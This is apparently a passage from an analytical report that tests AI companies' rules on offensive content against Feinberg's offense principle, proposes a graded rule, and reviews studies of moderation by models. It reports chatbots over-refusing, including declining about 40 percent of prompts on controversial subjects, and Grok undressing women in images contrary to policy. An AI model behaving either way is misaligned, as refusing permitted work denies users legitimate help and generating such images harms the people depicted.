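The rule against abusing individuals was a user-level default. If a user complained about a coworker's slow typing, the model was supposed to sympathize without insulting the coworker. But when a computer science professor asked to be roasted, the rules required the model to oblige, and OpenAI's sample answer mocked his receding hairline. In its 2026 explanation, OpenAI uses a roast to show how the whole system works, with the user's request generally prevailing over the lower-ranking default against abuse.

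Feinberg's test gives the same answer. The professor is the only target, he asked for the insults, and he can stop whenever he likes.

The default doesn't apply, though, when a user explicitly tells the model to be abusive, even if the target is someone else. A user who asks for a cruel limerick about Dana gives as clear an instruction as the professor did, but Dana hasn't agreed to it. OpenAI did add that the request mustn't violate its other principles, which would presumably rule out a campaign of harassment but might still allow a single limerick for the office group chat. The 2026 version may help, since Newsroom America reports that care also means attending to the circumstances of the people a model's work affects.

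### Hateful content

OpenAI put its rule against hateful content at root level, so consent couldn't override it. The rule covered slurs, insults and other demeaning language aimed at people because of traits such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. The model could quote or discuss such language for critical, analytical or educational purposes without endorsing it.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who enjoys taunting a gay schoolmate asks for new taunts. The model declines and offers jokes that don't put anybody down. Feinberg would surely agree, because the user is spiteful and the victim can't easily leave school. But OpenAI's rule didn't depend on either fact. Under it, the model would apparently also have had to refuse a gay comedian who wanted insults about his sexuality for a roast of himself. OpenAI captioned the professor's roast as one based on "non-protected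 characteristics", so a user could consent to jokes about his baldness but probably not to demeaning ones about his religion.

One reasonable argument for ignoring consent here is that the chatbot can't check who is asking. OpenAI used this argument for a different rule, against political persuasion tailored to one person. If the model wrote such persuasion for anyone who asked to be persuaded, people could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A bully could likewise claim to be gay and ask for a roast. But the roast would add little to the insults bullies usually have already, and refusing to write it would deny the comedian help with his act.

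The man's joke about Catholicism is difficult to classify. Religion is a protected trait, but the rule protects people rather than doctrines. A joke whose point is that Catholics are stupid demeans them, but a joke about confession doesn't necessarily do so. OpenAI's nearest example was a request to list reasons for putting Christians in camps, which doesn't help much in classifying a joke about confession.

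Two other examples show that the rule didn't measure offense. In one, a user looking for a roommate in Brooklyn wants an advertisement that excludes white people, and the model should leave out the exclusion. In the other, a user wants to exclude parents, and the model should write the advertisement as asked. A tired single mother might be more offended by the second advertisement than most white readers would be by the first. OpenAI's distinction depends on which traits warrant protection, so it is closer to Simester and von Hirsch's requirement that the conduct be wrongful than to Feinberg's weighing of how offended people feel.

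### Erotica and gore

The rule against erotica and extreme gore was less rigid. OpenAI made exceptions for scientific, historical, news, artistic and other suitable contexts, so the student asking what happens to a body underwater should get an answer. These exceptions reflect social value. The exception for hateful content didn't mention art, so it is less clear whether it covers the novelist with the hostile neighbor.

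The exception for art did not cover all fiction. When a user asked for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, OpenAI wanted the model to write a suggestive version without explicit detail, even though a story is presumably art. This would be partial compliance, and how good a substitute it is depends on what the user wanted.

OpenAI applied the rule equally to text, audio and images. Feinberg's test would be a little stricter with audio and images, because people have less chance to stop before the worst part.

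According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company gave its fixed rules and its system messages the same authority until September 2025, when it ranked the fixed rules higher. Since then, it has been able to vary its system-level rule on erotica by a user's age while keeping other bans the same for everybody. Sexual content involving minors remained prohibited in any context. If asked for a story about a high-school freshman having sex with his math teacher, the model was supposed to decline to write the sex and offer a story about the consequences.

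### Supplied text and good intentions

OpenAI generally let the model translate, summarize, classify or correct offensive text that users supplied, even if the model wouldn't have written it from scratch. It reasoned that a new version of text users already have gives them little that is dangerous, and that many other tools could do the same job. It also named content moderation as a legitimate use.

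The woman who receives a sexual insult in a language she can't read would therefore get her translation. OpenAI's reasoning doesn't fully fit her case, because she can't understand the message until the model translates it, and the translation will upset her. But the permission is right, because the other reasons for translating the message still apply. The model had to work only from the text she pasted in, and couldn't add new insults or follow a link to find more.

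OpenAI tells its models to assume the best about users' motives. Its example is a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first making the user justify the business ethically. Tobacco kills people, so this is a harder case than a dirty joke, and a user who asks for a dirty joke shouldn't have to justify the request either.

A model that assumes good faith can still point out a likely mistake. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the 2026 version, OpenAI gives the example of a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. The employee who wants to abuse his boss at midnight would get a chance to reconsider. If he insists, the choice is his under this passage, even if his boss would have preferred that the model refuse.

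### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's focus on rules of action. The constitution has a few hard constraints, such as those on weapons of mass destruction and child sexual abuse material, but none on offensiveness. For most requests, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh the benefits of helping against possible harms. Relevant factors include how severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it affects, whether they consented to the risk, and how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available.

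Most of the factors on that list are similar to Feinberg's, although Anthropic applies them to harm and he was weighing offense. Anthropic also counts it as a failure when Claude lectures people who didn't ask for moral advice or assumes bad intent on little evidence. It allows users to ask Claude to swear.

The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 banned sexually explicit content, including erotic chats. It made no general exception for adults who wanted such content, although they could consent to profanity.

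The December 2024 version of Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI banned hate speech, harassment and content made for sexual gratification. It allowed exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighed the harm, which is a fairly direct appeal to social value. Google was unusually frank in its guidelines for the Gemini app, which listed avoiding real-world harm *or offense* as an aim.

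Meta's policy for Llama 4, from April 2025, applied to people who build on the model. It focused on harm and illegality, forbidding, for example, harassment and the illegal supply of obscene material to minors, and had no general ban on erotica for adults. xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 banned pornographic depictions of real people, but not sexual material in general. xAI's written policy therefore drew the line in about the right place, between pictures that wrong someone and those that merely disgust people.

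### Which factors the rules include

| Factor in the offense test | Where it appears in the companies' rules |
|---|---|
| Consent | Roasts (OpenAI); swearing on request and accepted risks (Anthropic) |
| Avoidability | Only indirectly, through defaults that a user can change |
| Motive | Assuming good intentions (OpenAI); not assuming bad intent on thin evidence (Anthropic) |
| Audience | Rules that vary with age (OpenAI); supplying minors (Meta) |
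| Social value | Exceptions for art, science, news or education (OpenAI, Google) |
| Alternative opportunities | Text the user already has (OpenAI); help available elsewhere (Anthropic) |
| Intensity | "Extreme" gore (OpenAI) |
| Duration | None of these rules |

OpenAI and Anthropic treat the availability of material elsewhere as a reason to help, since a refusal would then prevent very little. For Feinberg, by contrast, the availability of alternatives made a restriction easier to justify.

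Even OpenAI's detailed rules on erotica, gore and abuse don't mention duration, and they apply equally to two lines and two hundred pages. The closest thing is in the principles OpenAI added in December 2025 for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model refuses sexualized or violent "immersive" role-play. A scene usually takes a while to become immersive, but the rule is meant to protect teenagers from harm rather than from prolonged disgust.

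Leaving duration out is mostly reasonable, because an adult can end a chat at any time. Duration matters more when material returns uninvited, as when a chatbot mentions the nurse's maggots in a conversation about rice. The 2026 version of the Model Spec has new guidance on memories and past chats, which Mowshowitz summarizes as using context without overgeneralizing from it. That guidance should cover such cases without a separate rule on duration.

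The rules also give no weight to the bare knowledge that a chatbot tells rude jokes. Feinberg would have approved of that.

### Harm, law, taste and reputation

The three goals in the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec are to release models that empower people, to prevent serious harm, and to protect the company's "license to operate" from legal and reputational damage. Earlier that year, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised freedom to create without "arbitrary restrictions" while keeping guardrails against "real harm". Neither statement makes preventing offense a goal in its own right.

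Some rules clearly rest on harm or law, such as the ban on sexual content involving minors and OpenAI's promised "hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. But an explicit story about two imaginary adults wrongs nobody, and OpenAI has said it wants to allow such stories in age-appropriate settings. The remaining reasons to restrict them are concern that children will get hold of them, taste, and the company's reputation.

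The rule on hateful content is harder to explain. OpenAI reserved root rules mostly for catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaking the law and undermining the chain of command. A demeaning joke that one person reads alone fits none of these categories, at least in the United States. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on privacy and legality, but this change doesn't explain the rule any better.

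Harm can still be a reason to refuse, because repeated slurs can do harm that a single one doesn't, and a chatbot with a billion users could produce a great many. This supports refusing insults that the user means to send to someone. It supports much less strongly a fixed ban that also covers what people read in private, where the company's reputation is probably the more important reason. OpenAI deserves some credit for listing reputation among its goals, but a user who asks for a joke and is told it would be "harmful" isn't given that reason.

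### ChatGPT's adult mode

With its plan for an adult mode, OpenAI tried to make offensive material easy to avoid instead of refusing to write it. The company acknowledged in its Model Spec that many users and operators had wanted a "grown-up mode" since the Spec's first version came out in May 2024.

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had relaxed its Model Spec to prohibit outright only sexual content involving minors, as Wilkins notes in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*. In December, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said she expected the feature to launch in the first quarter of 2026, but OpenAI missed both dates. As of September 6, 2026, the project had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT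 avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The age check made more progress. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it would automatically move users into a more protected version if they gave their age as 13 to 17 or its system estimated that they were under 18. According to IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), the system uses what people talk about, when and how often they use ChatGPT, and how old their accounts are. It can classify users as teenagers even if they have entered an adult's date of birth. Adults it misjudges can send a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

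An adult mode needs an age check to keep out people who are too young to consent, and an opt-in to show that the remaining users want the material. With both in place, the man who asks for a steamy story is in much the same position as Sable's callers with their credit cards and access codes, and offense gives almost no reason to refuse him. So far OpenAI has used the age check to restrict teenagers but not to give adults more freedom.

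The best excuse for the delay is that the age check may not work well enough. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, found that the guardrails for teenagers weren't working as promised. If a company can't reliably protect the teenagers it has identified, it should hesitate before adding pornography to the same product. This argument rests on harm to children, so it would justify a better check, and perhaps a long wait for one, but not a permanent refusal to write erotica for adults.

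### Whether models follow the rules

A good rule helps users only if the model follows it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that when OpenAI released the October 2026 version of its rulebook, it admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. OpenAI had made the same admission a year earlier.

OpenAI gives several reasons for the gap. Training can lag behind a change to the rules, or accidentally teach something that conflicts with them. It also can't cover every situation users will come up with. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. For example, a model that learned to avoid rude words might pass every test on hateful content and then refuse to translate the woman's message.

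OpenAI tests whether its models follow the Model Spec with a set of scenarios called Model Spec Evals, which it released in March 2026. The set tries to cover as many of the Model Spec's claims as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI concludes that its models have improved broadly over time, but acknowledges that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. A test like this can detect that a model mishandles roasts altogether, but it has too few examples for each rule to measure how often ordinary users have trouble getting a roast.

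Users' complaints are only weak evidence of a gap between the published rules and how chatbots behave. One person wrote on OpenAI's forum, under the heading *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, that ChatGPT had told him it would never allow explicit content, despite Altman's announcement. But a model is a poor source on its maker's plans, and erotica was still against the rules then, so the refusal may have been correct.

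The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has compared policies with behavior more systematically. For its first study, published in February 2024, Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama compared six chatbots' policies on hate speech and misinformation with international human rights standards, and judged the policies too broad and vague. They also gave the chatbots 140 prompts on controversial subjects, and the chatbots refused about 40 percent. In 2025 the think tank reported that chatbots had become more willing to write about contested subjects than a year earlier.

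Every chatbot declined to write a post opposing transgender women's participation in women's tournaments, but most agreed to write one in favor. A Catholic whose chatbot mocks the Pope but not the Dalai Lama could also complain of unequal treatment. The models are now very old, so the 40 percent figure is weak evidence about today's chatbots, but comparing responses to opposite requests is still a good way to check whether a company applies its rule evenly.

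Models can also be too permissive. xAI's policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people when Grok began undressing women in pictures on X, but xAI hadn't made Grok follow the policy.

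## The test applied to six requests

Feinberg gave no units for his factors, and AI companies' rules use most of the same factors without a method for combining them. The graded rule below, devised for this report, combines them. No company uses it, and other people could reasonably set its levels differently.

### A graded rule

1. Screen the answer for harm and illegality. If it would wrongfully set back somebody's interests, or break the law where the user is, the company's rules on harm or the law decide the matter, and the later steps don't apply.
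2. Rate the offense as low, medium or high, counting only people who will probably see or hear the answer. Start with how strongly they would react if it reached them unasked. Go up a level if the audience is very large or the exposure very long, and down a level if people can easily avoid it. If everyone in the audience has knowingly chosen it, the offense is low.
3. Rate the request on the same scale. Start with its importance to the user or its value to other people, whichever is higher. Go down a level if a milder answer would do the same job. If the user wants to hurt somebody, ignore its importance to him and count only its value to others.
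4. Compare the two ratings. If the offense is low, or lower than the request, the chatbot complies. If they are equal, it may put a notice before the answer. If the offense is one level higher, it may give a milder version, and if it is two levels higher, it may decline.
5. Treat those responses as upper limits. If something less restrictive would work as well, the chatbot should do that instead. If a rating depends on a fact that the user could easily supply, it can ask.

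In a tie, the most the user faces is a notice. This presumption in the user's favor is weaker than Feinberg's. That seems right because a refusal isn't a punishment.

If a user makes a request out of spite, the user's own interest in it no longer counts, but other people's interests still do. A mechanic may want to report his boss for fitting unsafe brakes mainly because he hates the man, but drivers still need the report.

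The legal screen gives different results in different countries. Simester and von Hirsch noted in 2002 that Germany and Sweden had general criminal laws against insult, though the victim usually had to bring the case, and that England's law was somewhat narrower. A chatbot might therefore have to refuse a request for an insulting message in Stockholm that it could at least consider in Chicago. If so, it should give the law as its reason.

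### Six requests

The table rates the answer that the chatbot would otherwise give. For the kitchen joke, that is a mildly dirty one.

| | Roast of the user | Limerick about a prophet | Slur list for a moderator | Explicit story for an adult | Insult sent to a colleague | Joke in a family kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Medium | High | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Spread | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
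| Duration | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Ease of avoidance | High | Medium | High | High | Low | Low |
| Consent | High | High | High | High | Low | Low |
| Offense overall | Low | Low | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Importance to the user | Low | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Value to others | Low | Low | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Milder answer would do | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | High |
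| Wish to hurt | Low | Low | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Request overall | Low | Low | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Response | Comply | Comply | Comply | Comply | Decline | Milder version |

The roast is an easy case because its target asked for it, and OpenAI's published rules also allow it. The chatbot might ask whether any subject is off limits, mostly to write a better roast.

The limerick about a prophet would probably upset more people than anything else in the table if they saw it without asking to. But its only reader is the man who asked for it, so the chatbot should write it. If he said he was going to tape it to the door of a place of worship, the chatbot should refuse, for the same reasons it should refuse to write a note to put through the Roma family's letterbox.

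The chatbot should give the moderator her list, preferably as a glossary. Even if it ignored her consent, the offense would rise only to medium, still below her request's high rating.

The user's age matters at the screening stage for the explicit story, because the worry about children is mostly about harm. If the company has verified that he is an adult and the characters are invented adults, the ratings give no reason to refuse him.

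The user wants a message telling Dana, the colleague whose presentations run over, that she is stupid and that everyone dreads hearing her speak. A notice wouldn't help her, because the user would read it and she would get the insult. A milder insult wouldn't either, because he would still be trying to hurt her. So the chatbot should decline and offer to write a blunt message about the length of her talks.

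In the kitchen, the chatbot should tell a clean joke, and send anything filthier that a parent asks for to her phone.

The chatbot would still give the four answers that only the requester will read even if someone rated them all high for strength, because consent makes the offense low. The other two results depend more on judgment. A reader who thinks adults should shrug off one rude message might rate the insult to Dana as medium in strength, and then the chatbot could just tone it down.

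### Removing a factor

One way to find out what a factor contributes is to leave it out and see which verdicts change.

| Left out | Verdicts that change |
|---|---|
| Avoidability | None |
| Duration | None |
| Motive | Insult: from declining to a milder version |
| Avoidability and consent together | Roast: milder version. Limerick: decline. Slur list and explicit story: notice |

It is surprising that leaving out avoidability changes nothing, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the crucial component. The explanation is that consent covers for it. Everyone in the table who could easily avoid the offense had also asked for it. With both factors gone, four of the six verdicts become stricter. (Leaving out consent alone changes only the limerick, which is too short to escape once you have started reading.)

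Avoidability can change the result by itself when many people may come across something they didn't ask for. Suppose a woman asks for a gory story for her horror website. The offense starts high because the gore is strong and the audience is large, but it drops to medium because any visitor can close the page. Her request also has medium weight, so the chatbot writes the story and suggests a warning at the top. Without avoidability, the offense would stay high and the chatbot could insist on less gore. Feinberg uses the same reasoning to argue against banning books.

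Duration has no effect here because none of the six exposures lasts very long. It would matter if the user set up an agent to send Dana a mildly sarcastic remark every morning for a year. Each remark alone would rate medium, but a year of them would rate high, and the chatbot could then decline instead of toning them down. The request would probably already have failed the harm screen, though, because it looks like harassment.

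If the test left out motive, the user's anger at Dana would count as a legitimate interest in expressing himself, like Cohen's interest in wearing his jacket. His request would rise to medium, and the chatbot could no longer decline outright. It would have to write a gentler insult to Dana, which would be silly.

Removing a single factor changes so little partly because the factors tend to occur together. A spiteful message usually goes to somebody who didn't ask for it and can't easily avoid it. Feinberg's own cases show the same pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the Skokie march with violent pornography. Violent pornography also offends many people deeply, but Feinberg would not have banned it for offensiveness. The march differed from it in target, motive and avoidability all at once. If pornographers had paraded through a neighborhood likely to be outraged, Feinberg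 would have stopped them too.

Six requests are a small sample, and whoever picks them can influence the result. A list with more emails and public posts would make avoidability look more important.

### A rule that counts only harm

A company could stop after the first step, refusing whatever is harmful or illegal and permitting everything else. This harm-only rule gives the same results as the graded rule for the roast, the limerick, the slur list and the explicit story.

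They give different answers in Dana's case. One insulting message will probably upset her but is unlikely to set back her interests. Feinberg wrote of offended states that they "are suffered for a time, and then go". The American legal scholar Louis Schwartz argued that offensive behavior does its audience psychological harm, which would bring Dana's distress under the harm rule. Simester and von Hirsch doubt this, because psychological harm requires more than feeling affronted, such as losing some of one's ability to think or judge. The message would harm her if it damaged her standing at work, or if he sent enough such messages to make her ill.

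The two rules also treat the kitchen joke differently, but this matters less than it seems. A harm-only rule allows the dirty joke without requiring it, so a company could use that rule for refusals and still have its chatbot tell clean jokes as a matter of manners. The insult is the only one of the six requests where the two rules disagree about refusing.

Simester and von Hirsch suggest a broader way to count harm that would cover both cases, which is to ask what would happen if an act were always permitted. If couples regularly had sex on buses, some people would stop taking the bus and lose an important way of getting around. Similarly, if kitchen assistants often told dirty jokes, many parents would unplug them. If colleagues could insult Dana whenever they liked, she might stop reading her messages and miss things she needs for work.

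This argument applies only if the act is already a wrong. Simester and von Hirsch imagine a man who so dislikes a neighbor walking her dog on his street that he stays in every morning and builds fences. His trouble and expense give the state no reason to stop the dog walker, because she has done nothing wrong. A Catholic who gives up a useful chatbot because it tells strangers jokes about his church is in much the same position.

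Simester and von Hirsch suspect that the only offenses worth criminalizing also involve harm, but they would still keep a separate offense principle rather than fold serious offense into a single rule about harm. One of their reasons is that avoidability counts for offense but not for harm. Assaults on 15th Street are no more acceptable because people can walk safely down 14th or 16th. But if someone dislikes nudity, it is reasonable to point out that the nudist beach has a sign. A company that classed gore as harmful to readers would find it hard to explain why the woman's horror website is acceptable, since readers' ability to close the page would no longer count for much.

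Harm-only rules can also prohibit more than they seem to. Jeremy Waldron counts an attack on people's dignity as harm when someone puts up posters or signs telling a minority that it doesn't belong, whereas Mill's version requires a direct violation of rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even Mill allowed society to prohibit some harmless acts if people do them in public, because they are then "a violation of good manners".

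For chatbots, the harm-only rule is a very good approximation. It is simpler, avoids the backfiring that Simpson worries about, and gives the right verdict on at least five of the six requests. But a chatbot following it would help a man send Dana a message meant only to hurt her, and that seems a good enough reason to keep a small role for offense.

### Judgment and fixed rules

The results of any balancing test are hard to predict. According to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), clear rules are easier to predict and check, and make a model harder to manipulate, but they can produce bad results in situations their writers didn't foresee. Judgment adapts to those situations but is less predictable.

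They generally prefer judgment, but think clear rules make more sense when mistakes would do severe harm, when the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. Judgment suits offense on the first point, because a wrong decision about a limerick does little harm. People could exploit the graded rule by pretending to be moderators, but they would gain only a list of slurs.

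OpenAI argues on practical grounds for more detailed rules. Without them, even a very intelligent model would have to judge each request afresh, usually without full information about the user's situation or what the user will do with the answer. With specific guidance, OpenAI can make those judgments in advance and reduce the variation in answers to similar prompts. OpenAI also wants its rules to be clear enough that one reader can write an answer to a realistic prompt and another can tell whether the rules allow it.

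*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that vague wording helps legislators agree on a law, because each can read their preferred meaning into it, but makes the law harder to interpret and enforce. American courts can strike down a law that is too vague to guide behavior, and the paper suggests that AI developers could adopt something similar. A rule against "offensive content" would then be an obvious candidate for removal.

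A company could do most of the balancing in advance and publish the results as fixed rules. These three would give the right verdict on all six requests:

- If the user asks for something that only he will see, write it.
- If it will reach somebody who didn't ask for it, don't write it to hurt them.
- If he hasn't said how rude it should be, keep it clean.

The second rule, however, fails on political satire. A user who wants to publish a cruel limerick about a senator's voting record may well intend to hurt her. Under the graded rule, the limerick's value to public debate still counts, so the chatbot should write it. A short list of rules, with the graded rule for unusual cases, would be better than a growing list of exceptions for politicians, then perhaps for bishops and chief executives.

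### Can models apply a criterion they are given?

The graded rule also requires a model to keep its ratings separate. A slur list contains strong language, but that doesn't make the moderator who requests it spiteful. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (September 2026), Zhang, Peng and Loftin tested whether models can make this kind of distinction.

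Four models classified texts as safe or unsafe under one criterion at a time. The appearance criterion covers explicit or repeated sensitive language but not a passing or joking mention. The intention criterion covers texts whose authors endorse or encourage harmful behavior. The demonstration criterion covers practical instructions or details that someone could copy. "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" is unsafe under the intention criterion but safe under the demonstration criterion, because the question contains no instructions.

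The texts came from four existing datasets of online comments, social media posts and conversations with chatbots. Those datasets had only general labels, and the researchers needed a separate label for each criterion, so they had GPT-4.1 score every text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as how much sensitive language it contained, how much the writer approved of what he described and whether the text gave steps to follow. The researchers didn't give GPT-4.1 the criteria. They used fixed formulas to turn its scores into labels.

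The models did well on the general labels. In a dataset of online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 92 percent of the unsafe texts and 91 percent of the texts that violated the appearance criterion, but only 25 percent of the texts that violated the intention criterion. GPT-5.2 caught 92, 94 and 33 percent. Gemini's overall accuracy on intention was still 92 percent because so few comments violated that criterion, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the low detection rate.

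The researchers then looked at texts that should get opposite answers under two criteria. For intention and demonstration, the models got both answers right 22 to 53 percent of the time in three of the datasets, but only 6 to 17 percent of the time in the dataset of chatbot conversations. Random guessing would get both right 25 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, classified the question about killing someone as unsafe under both criteria. It also classified a user's question about which piracy websites to avoid as supplying instructions for piracy.

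The labels are imperfect. Five people rated 200 of the texts, and their majority verdict matched the labels 82 percent of the time for appearance, 84 percent for intention and 98 percent for demonstration. Any two raters agreed only about 70 percent of the time on appearance and intention, so some of the models' mistakes were probably borderline cases. All four models are also well behind today's best. But disputed labels alone can't easily explain a result below chance. Most likely, the models confused whether the person means harm with whether the text teaches it.

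That confusion would make the graded rule unreliable, because one alarming word could raise the ratings for both strength and spite. It could also lead a model to refuse requests that a company had decided to allow. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an adult platform with strict age checks, which may reasonably permit legal sexual content while blocking anything exploitative.

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested permission more directly. It had more than 20 models apply four sets of rules, written for different settings, to 2,000 texts. The rules for shopping reviews banned insults, while those for live esports chat allowed most of them. When GPT-4.1 flagged a text, it was right 72 percent of the time under the shopping rules but 51 percent under the esports rules, so nearly half of the texts it flagged in esports chat were allowed. Some of that drop would happen with any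 model, because fewer texts break looser rules and a larger share of flags are then false alarms. Showing models two worked examples improved their average score only slightly.

A long list of rules creates a different problem because models apply it less consistently. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) simplified OpenAI's Model Spec into 57 rules and asked six models, including the recent Claude Haiku 5.5, whether 500 conversations broke any of the rules. The models judged the rules both separately and together. With only two rules, the combined verdict contradicted the separate ones in roughly 10 to 30 percent of conversations, and with all 57 this rose to 40 to 80 percent.

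More rules give a model more chances to find one of them broken, so the figure would tend to rise anyway. But the models also judged individual rules differently, nearly always more leniently, when they saw them alongside the others. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that advice about giving a ten-year-old melatonin broke the rule on regulated advice, but found no violation when it considered all 57 rules. In a balancing test, the factors are supposed to affect the final verdict, so such shifts aren't necessarily mistakes, but they would be if the presence of one factor changed the rating of another.

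One fix was to train a model to make its combined verdicts match its separate ones, which cut its inconsistency from 71 to 38 percent. Liao and colleagues had a model rewrite the rules. The two best versions both stated which rules took priority, and they resolved about a fifth of the conversations while creating new contradictions in 4 percent. Requiring models to go through every rule was less reliable, since it helped three models and made two worse.

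The method Zhang and colleagues used to produce their labels may be the best template for the graded rule. GPT-4.1 scored each feature without knowing what the score was for, and a formula turned the scores into labels. The results matched most people's judgment fairly well, even though GPT-4.1 is an old model. A chatbot could likewise rate strength, consent and the other factors, and leave the comparison to a few lines of code. Doing this for every joke would be slow, so a company might do it only for requests that its short rules don't settle.

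But those scores were based on the text alone, and the graded rule often depends on facts that aren't in the text. "Tell me a joke" has the same wording whether the speaker lives alone or has a six-year-old beside her.
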